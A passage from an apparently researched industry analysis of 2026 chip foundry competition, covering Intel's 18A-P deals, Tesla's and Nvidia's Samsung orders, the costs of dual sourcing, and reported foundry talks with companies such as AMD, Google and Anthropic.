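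The size of the contract and the date of production are both unknown. 박 (2026), in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*, points out that this makes it hard to judge what the deal will add to Intel's revenue. It isn't even clear in what sense the customer was the first. In 2024 Intel had announced that it would use 18A to make a chip designed by Microsoft and another for Amazon's AI systems. Socionext, a Japanese chip designer, had said in August 2026 that it would develop chips on 18A-P, and as Stan notes, Intel didn't explain how the new customer differed from that deal. (Perhaps the earlier customers had committed only to designing chips and the new one to buying wafers, but that is a guess.)

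On the same day, Intel and Microsoft announced a long-term agreement, which Rojas (2026) describes in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* as an expanded deal for Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Under the agreement, Microsoft will use EMIB, Intel's method of connecting several dies in one package, for chips it designs itself. 박 reports that this agreement is separate from the 18A-P contract. TSMC's C.C. Wei had welcomed competition in packaging, so Intel's packaging business may help TSMC rather than take customers from it.

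Tesla's agreement with Intel is harder to classify. In its first-quarter results, Intel announced that it had joined the Terafab project as a strategic partner alongside SpaceX, Tesla and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Intel cited its ability to design, manufacture and package chips at scale, but announced no order for a Tesla chip, no quantity and no date. The agreement is a plan to work together on chip manufacturing, and Tesla's wafer contract was still with Samsung. Intel's role in Terafab wasn't exclusive either, as TSMC was later in talks about the project.

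The evidence for an Apple deal is weaker, although Apple would be the most valuable customer. In June President Trump announced on Truth Social that Apple had agreed to build chips with Intel. Neither company confirmed it, according to Luke James (2026) in *Trump says Apple has agreed to 'build' chips with Intel*. Other reports linked Apple to 18A-P for future Mac processors, but as of 19 November Stan had found no confirmation from either company. The unnamed customer could be Apple, but there is no public evidence that it is.

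The evidence that Google turned to Intel is a single sentence in a June article by Edaily, a South Korean business newspaper. It says Google had reportedly given Intel part of the production of its next TPU because TSMC was short of capacity. "Production" could mean making the wafers or only packaging the chips, and packaging would show much less confidence in Intel's 18A process. Intel and Google have announced a collaboration on Xeon processors and custom chips for networking and similar tasks, but the announcement doesn't mention the TPU.

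Interest in 14A was wider. In September TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly* (2026) listed eight large chip buyers reportedly evaluating it. Evaluating a process costs little compared with a full design, and a company may do it partly to get a better price from TSMC. Intel moved the 14A design kit to version 0.9 in October, but Blackwood notes that Intel named no new high-volume customer for the process in its results. The lack of a new customer still roughly fit Intel's schedule, because in April its *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026) had put the first design commitments for 18A-P and 14A between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027.

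### What US government backing adds

Intel received $5.7 billion from the US government in the third quarter of 2025, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Intel Corporation Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*, and the government became a large shareholder. Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank put money in as well. Hartware reproduces the release in which Intel's finance chief said these investments gave the company more flexibility. Intel also holds shares in escrow for the Commerce Department and releases them as it carries out Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the government. (Intel's share price rose so much in the second quarter of 2026 that revaluing these shares cost it about $12.5 billion on paper and turned a profit into a loss.)

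The main benefit for customers is probably that Intel's foundry is less likely to shut down. Samsung's memory business gives its foundry similar protection. Nvidia's investment gives it a reason to want Intel to succeed, but owning Intel shares doesn't require it to buy wafers from Intel.

The government can also push customers towards Intel. In July iClarified's *Apple's Plan to Use Intel for Chip Production Came After White House* (2026) relayed a report that Apple's plan followed pressure from the White House during talks on chip tariffs. If so, an Apple order would be weaker evidence of Intel's quality than one placed for technical reasons. Still, Apple would be unlikely to risk a Mac processor on a process it expected to fail.

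Politics also makes location more important. Taiwan's "N-2" rule could stop TSMC from making its most advanced chips abroad, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Set to Benefit from TSMC’s ‘N-2’ Rule* (2025). The article, citing Korean media, described this as an opening for Samsung's planned fab in Taylor, Texas. But Intel was already making 18A chips in Arizona, so a company that cared most about American production had a reason to consider Intel first. None of this directly raises yields or makes a design kit easier to use.

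### Rapidus and SMIC

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, is developing a 2nm process with government money and technology from IBM. It started a pilot line in Hokkaido in 2025, showed a working 2nm transistor that summer, and planned to begin volume production in 2027. In 2026 it could have made test chips for Nvidia or Tesla, but not products in quantity.

SMIC, China's largest foundry, has plenty of production experience, but export controls prevent it from buying EUV equipment. It instead prints fine layers in several passes with older machines, which adds cost and tends to lower yield. By the end of 2025 its best chips were roughly comparable to 5nm. Even if its process had been better, Nvidia and Tesla couldn't realistically have used it, because the United States put SMIC on a trade blacklist in 2020 and restricts exports to China of the technology behind advanced AI chips.

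### How the three compared

By June the trade press was describing Samsung and Intel as competitors for the orders TSMC couldn't fill, as in Tsai (2026), *TSMC 3nm lead times surpass one year as Samsung faces Intel*. The last row of the table uses a total of three years for design and ramp-up, the low end of TSMC's estimate.

| | TSMC | Samsung | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nm-class process in production | N2 | SF2 | 18A; 18A-P in risk production |
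| Outside customers | Apple first, then Qualcomm, AMD and others | Makers of mining machines; Tesla under contract | Microsoft and Amazon, announced for 18A in 2024; Socionext and one unnamed company for 18A-P |
| Location of capacity | Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | South Korea, with Taylor, Texas, to follow | Arizona |
| Earliest large volume for a new customer starting in March 2026 | 2029, if TSMC has wafers free | 2029, or sooner with an existing Samsung design | 2029 |

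For a company without an existing design, the choice between Samsung and Intel in March therefore mattered mostly for chips planned for 2029, when the main question would be which foundry had capacity. TSMC's 2nm lines were reportedly booked, and in September TrendForce's *Samsung Taylor Fab Reportedly Fully Booked for 2nm by Tesla, Broadcom, Arm* (2026) relayed a Korean report that Samsung's first Texas fab was also fully booked before it opened. If that report is right, Intel's small number of outside customers could become an advantage.

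Asia Business Daily's version of the claim was close to the truth in March. Intel could make 2nm-class chips and had announced Microsoft and Amazon as 18A customers in 2024, but it was producing very little for other companies. It was also short of capacity for its own products and was warning that it might not continue to 14A. Samsung had a signed $16.5 billion contract with Tesla. By early December, Intel still hadn't disclosed an 18A order of that size, but it had signed an 18A-P customer, which made it a second alternative for companies that could wait for 18A-P to reach volume production.

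## What did Tesla and Nvidia actually give Samsung to make?

The Tesla and Nvidia orders to Samsung that Chosun's headline paired in March 2026 had little in common. Tesla had signed a long contract for future chips on Samsung's newest process, and Samsung still wasn't making any of them in volume by early December. Nvidia ordered a 4nm chip designed by another company's team, and Samsung was mass-producing it by August.

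### Tesla's contract of July 2025

Samsung announced the contract in a regulatory filing on 28 July 2025. According to The Korea Times, the contract is worth $16.54 billion and runs from 24 July 2025 to 31 December 2033. Another South Korean newspaper, 경향신문, puts the value at 22.76 trillion won. Samsung called the customer only "a global tech company" and kept other terms confidential. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, then revealed on X that the customer was Tesla. He wrote that Samsung's "giant new Texas fab," in Taylor near Austin, would be dedicated to making a chip called AI6.

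Samsung disclosed the deal's value and dates, while Musk identified the customer, the chip and the fab. Musk also wrote that $16.5 billion was the bare minimum and that actual output would probably be several times higher, though Samsung's filing contains no such promise.

The contract is worth 7.6% of Samsung's 2024 sales, but it runs for almost eight and a half years. That averages about 2.7 trillion won ($2 billion) a year, or less than 1% of annual sales. The money probably won't arrive evenly, because AI6 is years from production. If Samsung starts volume production at the beginning of 2029 or 2030, it will have four or five years to earn most of the total.

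Tesla's $16.5 billion would buy roughly 550,000 wafers at $30,000 each, about what TSMC reportedly charges for 2nm. Over four or five years, that is between 9,000 and 11,500 wafers a month, or about a tenth of the 2nm capacity that Tom's Hardware estimated for TSMC at the end of 2026. Samsung may charge less, which would get Tesla more wafers, and some of the money may pay for other chips or packaging.

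### What are AI5 and AI6?

Tesla designs its own processors for inference, which means running an AI model after its training is finished. The current one, AI4, runs the Full Self-Driving software in Tesla's cars. Samsung already makes it, on a 7nm-class process. AI5 and AI6 are the next two generations. (In November 2026 Tesla renamed the series SI4, SI5 and SI6, for "super intelligence," as Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* reports. Most other coverage uses the older names.)

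Musk says AI5 will have about ten times the raw computing power of AI4, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4's Raw*. The November roadmap lists a target of 40 times AI4's performance. Most of the difference is a further fivefold gain that Musk expects from fitting the chip more closely to Tesla's software. AI6 is supposed to reach 80 times AI4's performance, or twice AI5's. Tesla hasn't published an absolute figure for AI4, so outsiders can't use these multiples to compare the chips reliably with Nvidia's.

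On 22 November Musk said AI5 would go first into Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots and AI training clusters, rather than its cars. He considers AI4 good enough to drive more safely than a person, according to *马斯克：特斯拉AI6芯片有望创下单块晶圆可用算力的纪录* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

This makes early demand for Samsung's wafers depend partly on a robot that Tesla can't yet mass-produce. On Tesla's October earnings call, Musk said it would take at least another year, possibly longer, to reach a rate of one million robots a year, according to a translation by the Chinese news service Cailian Press. He didn't expect to deliver any to other companies until the end of 2027. Musk has predicted that AI5 will be one of the most-produced AI chips in history. That will take longer if Optimus is late, although the training clusters could use some of the chips in the meantime.

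### AI5 has two makers, AI6 has one

When Tesla signed the contract, Musk said TSMC would make AI5, first in Taiwan and then in Arizona, according to TrendForce's *Samsung to Produce Tesla's AI6 Chips, Escalating 2nm Race with TSMC* (2025). By October 2025, the Korean press was reporting that Samsung would also make AI5, on its 2nm process in Taylor, according to TrendForce's *Samsung 3Q Profit Hits 3-Year High on Memory, Foundry* (2025). Tesla's November 2026 roadmap confirmed that both companies would make the chip, TSMC on a 3nm process and Samsung on a 2nm one.

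AI5 is therefore a real case of dual sourcing. Musk said the two versions would differ slightly because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently." Apple once used processors from both companies in the same iPhone model, and customers complained when TSMC's version turned out to use less power. Tesla could have the same problem with its robots, and its two foundries, unlike Apple's, are using different classes of process.

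Samsung's version of Tesla's AI5 chip is behind TSMC's. A chip reaches "tape-out" when its designers hand over the finished layout for manufacturing. Musk announced in April 2026 that Tesla had taped out AI5 to both companies, but Samsung still had to fit the design to its own process. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reports that a Samsung engineer wrote on LinkedIn in July that the Samsung version had reached tape-out and that the Taylor fab would make it. The engineer deleted the post after newspapers reported on it, and Samsung declined to comment. *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026) places Samsung's tape-out several months after TSMC's.

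(One detail doesn't fit. Musk had posted a photograph of an AI5 marked "KR 2613," which Nam reads as a prototype made in South Korea in the 13th week of 2026, more than three months before the LinkedIn post. Perhaps it was an earlier test version, or someone in Korea had only packaged it.)

In September, Design & Reuse's *Samsung Starts 2nm AI5 Chip Production for Tesla FSD and Optimus* reported, based on a single account on X, that Samsung had begun making prototypes in Taylor. Farooqui (2026), in *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early*, also reported that the fab was starting ahead of schedule for Tesla. The reports are plausible because prototypes would be a normal next step after a tape-out in July, but Tesla has to test and approve any prototypes before Samsung can start mass production.

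In July, Musk said he expected AI5 to enter high-volume production around the middle of 2027, according to 황 (2026) in *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감*. In October, he said Tesla planned to start putting the chip into Optimus in April 2027. Since TSMC's version was months ahead, the first robots may well use TSMC's chips. Whether Samsung can supply its share on time depends on how quickly it ramps up 2nm production in Taylor, as Liang (2026) points out in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*.

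Samsung is the only announced maker of AI6, which it will also build on a 2nm-class process in Taylor. In June 2026, Tesla's engineers were still reviewing the design. That month, 권 (2026) wrote in *엔비디아 자율주행칩 품는 삼성 파운드리…TSMC 병목에 '흑자 전환' 전망도*, an article for the Korean site iNews24, that Samsung would start producing both AI5 and AI6 in the second half of 2026, which can't have been right for AI6.

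The expected production date for AI6 has moved back. In June, IT之家 calculated that production would start in the second half of 2028, based on AI5's schedule and Musk's aim of a new chip every nine months. In November, 快科技's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026), which relays the Tom's Hardware report, gave 2029 to 2030, a slip of about six months to two years. It's hard to know how much of this is a real delay, because the earlier date was only an extrapolation from a very ambitious target. TrendForce had warned in July 2025 that the deal was unlikely to produce much before 2028.

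A delay to AI6 would also put Samsung in competition with Terafab, where Tesla aims to start volume production in the third quarter of 2028. But the November roadmap still assigned AI6 to Samsung, and Musk tends to set optimistic dates, so Terafab is probably a bigger threat to Samsung's orders for later chips than to its AI6 order.

### Did the shortage at TSMC bring Tesla to Samsung?

Tesla signed eight months before the March 2026 reports, so those reports can't have described its reason for signing. According to TrendForce, the talks had already been going on for some time. TSMC hadn't begun volume production at 2nm when the talks ended.

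An *expected* shortage is a more plausible motive. Tesla was buying capacity for the years up to 2033, and it had to think about who would make the chips for the millions of robots it plans to build. Being a mid-sized customer at TSMC, behind Apple and Nvidia, would have been uncomfortable even before the wait for TSMC's capacity became news. Tesla's contract with Samsung averages $2 billion a year, about what TSMC took in every five days in the first quarter of 2026.

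The later decision to have Samsung make AI5 as well is better evidence that Tesla was worried about supply. Tesla already had a foundry for that chip and took on the cost of a second design anyway. It most likely wanted more chips than TSMC alone would supply, or a backup in case either foundry ran into trouble. But the Korean press had reported this decision too by October 2025, so it was hardly a reaction to the events of the following March.

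Price may have mattered, but the terms are confidential, so this can't be checked. Tesla was in a strong position to bargain. Reuters' *Tesla-Samsung $16.5 billion supply deal may spur chipmaker's US contract business* (2025) reports that Samsung had delayed the Taylor project because it struggled to keep and attract big customers. A foundry that has already spent billions on a plant without a major customer has good reason to offer the first one a discount.

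The location is easier to document. Musk's announcement was about the Texas fab, which he joked was conveniently close to his house. Tesla's headquarters and one of its largest factories are in the Austin area. TSMC couldn't offer 2nm production in the United States soon, since its second Arizona fab is meant for 3nm and the "N-2" rule may keep newer processes in Taiwan. A customer that wanted 2nm-class chips made in the United States had to choose between Samsung and Intel, and in July 2025 Intel hadn't yet shipped a product on 18A.

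Musk wrote that Samsung had agreed to let Tesla help make production more efficient, which he called a critical point, and that he would walk the production line in person. This may be more than showmanship, since Qualcomm's engineers had done something similar at Samsung before Qualcomm left for TSMC. TSMC seems unlikely to give one of its smaller customers the same access.

The evidence suggests that Tesla went to Samsung mainly because it could be the most important customer of a new fab close to home. The prospect of a shortage at TSMC was probably a secondary reason, though by the summer of 2026 the shortage had given Tesla good reason to be glad of the arrangement.

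### Nvidia's order is for a Groq chip

Groq is an American startup that designs language processing units (LPUs), which are chips for running language models quickly. DIGITIMES's *Nvidia-Groq US$20 billion acquisition* (2026) describes Nvidia's December 2025 deal with Groq as a non-exclusive licence for Groq's technology worth about $20 billion, with key staff moving to Nvidia. Many articles call the deal an acquisition, as does the title of this one.

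Groq announced in August 2023, more than two years before the Nvidia deal, that Samsung would make Groq's next generation of chips on a 4nm process. Nvidia therefore took over a design made for Samsung's process. Moving it to TSMC would have required redoing the physical design and waiting for production capacity that was already fully booked. This is what the analyst on TSMC's April call meant by "historical reasons."

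The chip is now called the Groq 3, or LP30. *Samsung Foundry begins full mass production of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX chip* (Shaik, 2026) dates the first announcement to March 2026, the month of Nvidia's GTC conference, so Samsung had apparently started making the chip by then. On 24 August, Nvidia announced full mass production and named the AI cloud company Nebius as the first customer, but gave no purchase volume or delivery date. Samsung makes all the LPUs, according to *엔비디아, '삼성 생산' 추론칩 '그록3' 양산 돌입…네비우스 첫 고객* (권, 2026).

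Nvidia sells the chips in a rack called the LPX, which links 256 of them. Each chip keeps its data in on-chip SRAM, whereas a GPU fetches data from separate memory chips. SRAM is very fast but takes up a lot of silicon, so one chip can't hold much data and a large model has to be spread over many chips. Nvidia plans to use GPUs for training and general computing, and the LPX to speed up generating answers.

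The Groq 3 is useful in a shortage because it needs no wafers from TSMC. Since it works from SRAM, it should also avoid the HBM and CoWoS packaging that were holding back other AI processors. If LPX racks take over part of the work of answering users, the same number of GPUs can serve more users. But Nvidia sells the LPX to work alongside its GPUs, not replace them, so its sales still depend on TSMC.

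The volume is substantial for Samsung. *Samsung Foundry sees higher 4nm volumes as Nvidia ramps Groq 3* (Wang, 2026) estimates it at about 10,000 wafers a month, rising above 15,000 in 2027, though neither company has published a figure. At the lower rate, Samsung would process 120,000 wafers a year for Nvidia, a little over a quarter of the N3 wafers that Chiam and colleagues expected phone chips to use in 2026. That would make the 4nm Groq work in 2026 about as large in wafers as Tesla's whole contract might be at its peak, though a 4nm wafer sells for less than a 2nm one.

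Samsung could still lose the next generation of LPUs. Nvidia has planned two more, the LP35 for the later part of the Rubin generation and the LP40 for the Feynman generation. Jun Young-hyun, the head of Samsung's chip division, met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in Seoul on 8 June and said afterwards that the companies were discussing further work together. But TSMC's C.C. Wei had said in April that TSMC was working with its customer on "their next-generation LPU." IT之家's *三星电子全永铉：正与英伟达商讨下一代Groq LPU合作事宜* (2026) reports both remarks. Nvidia may be planning to give each foundry one of the two chips, or it may be letting them compete. Either way, TSMC's work on a successor supports the view that Nvidia inherited Samsung as a supplier and didn't choose it for the long term.

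### Car chips and memory

Jun also said in June that Samsung was working with Nvidia on self-driving chips, the first time the company had confirmed this. Jun mentioned self-driving chips and Groq chips on the 4nm and 8nm processes together, but did not say which chip used which process or name any car chip.

The 8nm work is probably Orin, Nvidia's older car processor, which Samsung has made for years. The reports of a new car order concern its successor, Drive AGX Thor, which TSMC had been making for Nvidia. The 4nm part of Jun's statement could refer to Thor, but the Groq 3 alone would also explain it. Samsung hasn't announced an order for Thor, so any talks are best treated as preliminary. Lee Jong-hwan of Sangmyung University told 권 that the volume of Nvidia's 4nm and 8nm work was unknown, but expected it to grow if production went smoothly.

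If Thor did move, it would be stronger evidence of a shift than the Groq 3, because Nvidia would be moving one of its own designs from TSMC and paying to redo the layout. It would presumably do this to free TSMC's 4nm wafers for more profitable chips.

Memory that Samsung designs and sells to Nvidia isn't a foundry order, even though Samsung's foundry makes the base die underneath it. At the June meeting, Jun and Huang also discussed HBM4E, the next version of high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia already had samples of it, and the two companies were looking as far ahead as HBM5, according to Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026).

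### Have Nvidia's main GPUs moved to Samsung?

As of early December 2026, there was no sign that Nvidia had moved any of its main data-centre GPUs to Samsung. TSMC makes both Blackwell and Rubin, and even in the March story about Feynman, that platform stayed at TSMC.

Nvidia was part of the reason others were looking beyond TSMC. TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026), summarising a Nikkei Asia report, attributes AMD's interest in Samsung to Apple and Nvidia having already booked TSMC's capacity at 2nm and below. The only Nvidia-related chip the article places at Samsung is the LP30.

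In late October the Korean business site Newsway reported that Samsung's cooperation with Nvidia was becoming more concrete, and that Samsung had a strategic agreement with Broadcom, an American chip designer. The report on Nvidia may reflect only that Samsung was by then mass-producing the Groq 3 and discussing what would follow it. If Samsung wins the LP40, headlines will probably say it is making chips for Feynman, which would be true of the platform, though the GPU at its centre could still come entirely from TSMC.

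The table shows what each customer had given Samsung, or might still give it, by early December.

| Chip | Samsung process | Fab | Status | Expected volume date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla AI5 (also at TSMC, on 3nm) | 2nm | Taylor, Texas | Statements by Musk; unclear if the 2025 contract covers it | Around mid-2027 |
| Tesla AI6 | 2nm-class | Taylor, Texas | Contract, with the chip named by Musk | 2029 to 2030 |
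| Nvidia Groq 3 (LP30) | 4nm | Not disclosed | Nvidia announcement | In mass production since August 2026 |
| Nvidia's next LPU (LP35 or LP40) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Talks confirmed by Samsung; TSMC also working on a next-generation LPU | Not disclosed |
| Nvidia car chip, probably Orin | 8nm | Not disclosed | Samsung statement that didn't name the chip | Already in production, if it is Orin |
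| Nvidia Drive AGX Thor | Possibly 4nm | Not disclosed | Preliminary talks at most | None |
| Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs | None | None | No order; made by TSMC | None |

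## Which other companies turned to Samsung, and how firm are their orders?

After March 2026, the press linked about a dozen more companies to Samsung's foundry. By early December, none of them had announced a contract like Tesla's, with a value and an end date. Broadcom had signed a memorandum with Samsung, and Samsung said it had won 2nm orders from a large cloud company that it didn't name. Most of the other evidence comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Nikkei Asia, the American technology publication The Information, or Korean newspapers. The table starts with the best-supported cases.

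| Customer | Chip | Samsung process | Earliest volume | Evidence by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Wireless and other communications chips | 2nm and below | Not disclosed | Memorandum announced in July |
| Qualcomm | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Press report of a new contract |
| AMD | Some CPUs | Probably SF2P | 2028 | Memorandum to discuss foundry work; reported talks and test run |
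| Google | Part of its Icefish AI processor | 2nm | 2028 | Reported talks |
| Google, Amazon | Axion 3 and Graviton 6 server CPUs | 2nm | 2028 | Reported as possible orders |
| Anthropic | Custom AI chip | 2nm | Not disclosed | Reported talks; unconfirmed claims of an order |
| Arm | AI chips for smart devices | 2nm | Not disclosed | One press report of an order |
| BYD | Self-driving chips | 4nm and 2nm | Not disclosed | Reported talks |
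| OpenAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | A remark the company played down the next day |
| Apple | No leading-edge chip | None | None | A passing mention as a customer |

### Broadcom's $200 billion

Broadcom designs networking and wireless chips, and helps other companies design their own AI processors. Samsung's announcement, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Samsung Electronics and Broadcom expand strategic collaboration across memory and foundry tech*, describes a memorandum of understanding between the two companies, which sets out plans and usually doesn't oblige anyone to buy anything. The companies expect their collaboration, including memory, to be worth more than $200 billion through 2030. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that sum as a contract for Samsung to make Broadcom's chips, which would be twelve times the size of Tesla's contract.

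Memory probably accounts for most of the $200 billion. Spread over five years, that is $40 billion a year, enough to buy about 110,000 2nm wafers a month at $30,000 each. This is more than Tom's Hardware's estimate for all of TSMC's 2nm lines at the end of 2026, and Samsung is very unlikely to make that many for one customer. High-bandwidth memory is expensive, though, and the AI processors Broadcom helps design need a lot of it.

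The announcement names only wireless communication chips as 2nm products. Yang's Reuters report, *Samsung Elec wins $200 billion Broadcom AI chip partnership, boosting foundry push*, also describes the foundry work as communications chips. Making these would still help fill Samsung's fabs, and Broadcom's engineers would learn Samsung's 2nm process, which they could later offer to the companies whose AI processors they help design. The memorandum seems broad enough to allow that, since it also covers advanced packaging for AI and networking chips.

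Some orders may have followed. In September, the Korean newspaper Munhwa Ilbo cited unnamed sources linking Broadcom's communications chips to Samsung's Texas fab, according to TrendForce.

### Why is it so hard to use two foundries?

Most of the other companies in the table already have their chips made at TSMC. Suppose one of them has a processor designed for TSMC's N2 and wants Samsung to make it on SF2 as well. The design starts as code that describes what the chip does in each clock cycle. This code doesn't depend on the process, so the engineers can reuse nearly all of it. They have to redo most of what comes after:

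1. Software translates the code into standard cells, which are small ready-made groups of transistors that each do one simple job. Samsung's cells differ from TSMC's in size, speed and power use, so the engineers have to run the translation again with Samsung's library.
2. The company replaces the larger ready-made blocks, such as on-chip memory and the circuits that communicate with HBM. Each of these exists as a layout for one particular process. If nobody offers a Samsung version, someone has to design one and test it in silicon first.
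3. The engineers arrange the cells and connect them with wires, following Samsung's rules on widths and spacing.
4. They check that every signal arrives on time, at every temperature and voltage the chip will face. When some don't, the engineers move cells or change the logic and check again. They may go around this loop many times.
5. Samsung makes a new set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer, and runs prototype wafers. The customer tests the chips, fixes any errors and approves the packaging.

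A company coming from TSMC's N3 would also have to switch from FinFETs to gate-all-around transistors.

No company in the table has published what this costs. As a rough illustration, 300 engineers at $300,000 a year each would cost $135 million over 18 months. Masks and prototypes add tens of millions of dollars, and a serious error can mean paying for some of the masks twice. If the total is $200 million, the extra cost per chip is $40 for a company that sells five million chips and $2,000 for one that sells 100,000. The company also can't use those engineers on its next chip, which may matter more than their salaries.

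Companies normally have little reason to split an order between two foundries, because they can also end up with smaller discounts from both. In a shortage, though, a second foundry might allow a company to sell 100,000 more AI processors. At $20,000 each, they would bring in $2 billion in revenue for the $200 million it spent. Cloud companies and the largest chip designers can take that risk, but a start-up usually has to choose one foundry.

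Samsung's version of Tesla's AI5 chip reportedly reached tape-out only about three months after TSMC's, but Tesla had apparently planned to use both foundries well before either tape-out. A company that finished its TSMC design before considering Samsung would probably need much longer.

### AMD and Qualcomm

A multi-project wafer run is a cheaper way to try out a foundry, because several companies put their designs on the same wafer and share the cost of the masks. Late in 2025, TrendForce relayed a report that Samsung and AMD planned to use such a run to test whether Samsung's SF2P process was fast and efficient enough for AMD's chips. The chip was believed to be Venice, AMD's next server CPU. AMD was supposed to decide on a contract around January 2026, and industry sources thought production was highly likely.

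But January passed without a contract announcement. In March, AMD and Samsung signed a memorandum about memory, in which they agreed only to "discuss opportunities" for foundry work, according to Reuters' *Samsung Elec and AMD sign MoU on AI memory, explore foundry partnership* (2026). In AMD's release (2026), however, Samsung's Jun Young-hyun listed "cutting-edge foundry" among the two companies' shared interests. In June, Nikkei Asia's sources said that AMD was in talks about making some CPUs at Samsung from 2028, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Foundry Reportedly in Talks with AMD for 2028 CPU Production* (2026). TechSpot mentions a rumour that Samsung had already secured contracts for future server CPUs on SF2P.

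AMD seems interested in Samsung but has been in no hurry. According to SamMobile (2025), AMD named TSMC as the leader at 2nm in May 2025 without ruling out Samsung. More than a year later, its public position had hardly changed.

Qualcomm may have gone beyond talks. TechSpot, summarising Nikkei Asia, reports that Qualcomm has signed new contracts with both Samsung and TSMC. The headline calls Qualcomm a new client, although it had used Samsung for years. Qualcomm knows Samsung's problems better than most companies, having moved its best phone chips to TSMC because of them. But TechSpot's summary doesn't identify the chip or the process. A contract for a flagship Snapdragon at 2nm would show that Qualcomm has regained a lot of confidence in Samsung, far more than a contract for a cheaper chip on an older process would.

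### Why would Google start with a secondary die?

On 11 June, The Information cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that Google was in talks for Samsung to make part of its tenth-generation TPU, codenamed Icefish. Reuters relayed the report in Rooprai's *Google in talks with Samsung to make part of next-gen chip* but couldn't verify it. Samsung declined to comment.

Icefish would combine separate dies in one package. TSMC would make the die that does the calculations, on its 1.4nm process, and Samsung would make the input/output (I/O) die, which moves data between the processor and its memory, on its 2nm process. Icefish was still being designed in June, and mass production would start in 2028 at the earliest, according to *TSMC만으론 부족했나…구글, 삼성전자 2나노 검토說* (박, 2026).

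Each die would have only one maker, so this isn't dual sourcing. Google avoids designing the same die twice and needs fewer TSMC wafers, but it has no backup supplier for either die. If Samsung's I/O die is late, Google can't finish the processor, no matter how many compute dies TSMC delivers.

Google has good reasons to begin with the input/output (I/O) die. The compute die largely determines how fast a TPU is and how much power it uses, so Google would want the best process available for it. I/O circuits usually gain less from a newer process. If the I/O die is much smaller than the compute die, it is also less likely to have a defect. With 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the textbook formula gives a yield of about 55% for a die of 2 square centimetres and 9% for one of 8. Google can also test the I/O dies and discard the faulty ones before packaging, so a poor yield would add expense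 and delay but needn't waste any of TSMC's compute dies.

According to The Information, cited in TweakTown's *Google is in talks with Samsung to build next-gen 'Icefish' TPU*, Samsung's experience with memory was also a key factor because the die has to work closely with HBM. Samsung can also supply the memory, die and packaging together, which may appeal to Google during a memory shortage even if Google isn't fully convinced by the 2nm process.

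Three days before the Samsung report, The Information reported that Google was also talking to Intel about more than three million TPUs for 2028. MediaTek, the Taiwanese chip designer working on Icefish, was reportedly helping Google negotiate with all three foundries.

### Server processors for Google and Amazon

Google's Axion and Amazon's Graviton are server CPUs that the companies design for their own data centres. (TechSpot wrongly calls Axion an AI accelerator.) In June, Nikkei Asia reported talks about the next Axion. On 29 November, the Korean outlet Economy Tribune reported that Samsung was a candidate to become a second maker of both Axion 3 and Graviton 6. According to Voltgrid News' *Samsung 2nm Reportedly Eyed for Graviton 6, Axion 3 Orders From 2028* (2026), the chips could appear as early as the second half of 2027, but Samsung wouldn't get volume orders before 2028. The first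 batches would probably come from TSMC.

The interest in CPUs makes sense because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running other software, do more of their work on CPUs. AI servers have had about one CPU for every eight accelerators, but TrendForce, cited by Economy Tribune, expects that to become one for every one or two. Those CPUs would compete with the accelerators for TSMC's wafers. Brokerages estimated that TSMC's 3nm supply would fall about 600,000 wafers short of demand in 2026.

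The evidence for an order is much weaker. Economy Tribune relied on unnamed industry sources and gave no quantity or price. It also noted that Amazon's chip unit is designing the next Graviton with software from Cadence, which works closely with Samsung. But Cadence also supplies tools for TSMC's processes, so this is very little evidence of who will make the chip. On 2 December, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026) still described Amazon and Google as only considering Samsung.

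### Anthropic and OpenAI

On 2 July, The Information first reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was discussing a custom AI chip with Samsung, in *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. The talks were at an early stage, and Anthropic hadn't decided what the chip would do or how powerful it would be, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly in talks with Samsung to manufacture custom AI chip* (2026). On 16 July, 钟 (2026), in *三星晶圆代工拿下Anthropic自研AI芯片制造订单，采用2nm工艺*, relayed a claim from Korea's NewsWorks that Samsung had decided to accept the order.

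Anthropic confirmed on 5 August that it was building a chip design team, according to Liu's *Anthropic bets on in-house chips, reshaping ASIC orders* (2026). By October, HardverFokusz's *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (2026) was listing detailed specifications, including power use of 1,300 watts and a first run of about 200,000 chips, with Broadcom doing the design work. It gives no source for any of this. According to the July report, the chip's purpose was still undecided, so it could hardly have had a finished specification three months later unless that report was out of date.

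Samsung invested in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May, as did SK Hynix and Micron, according to the Miami Herald. Of the three, only Samsung runs a leading-edge foundry. That makes talks more likely, but Anthropic has no obligation to buy wafers from an investor.

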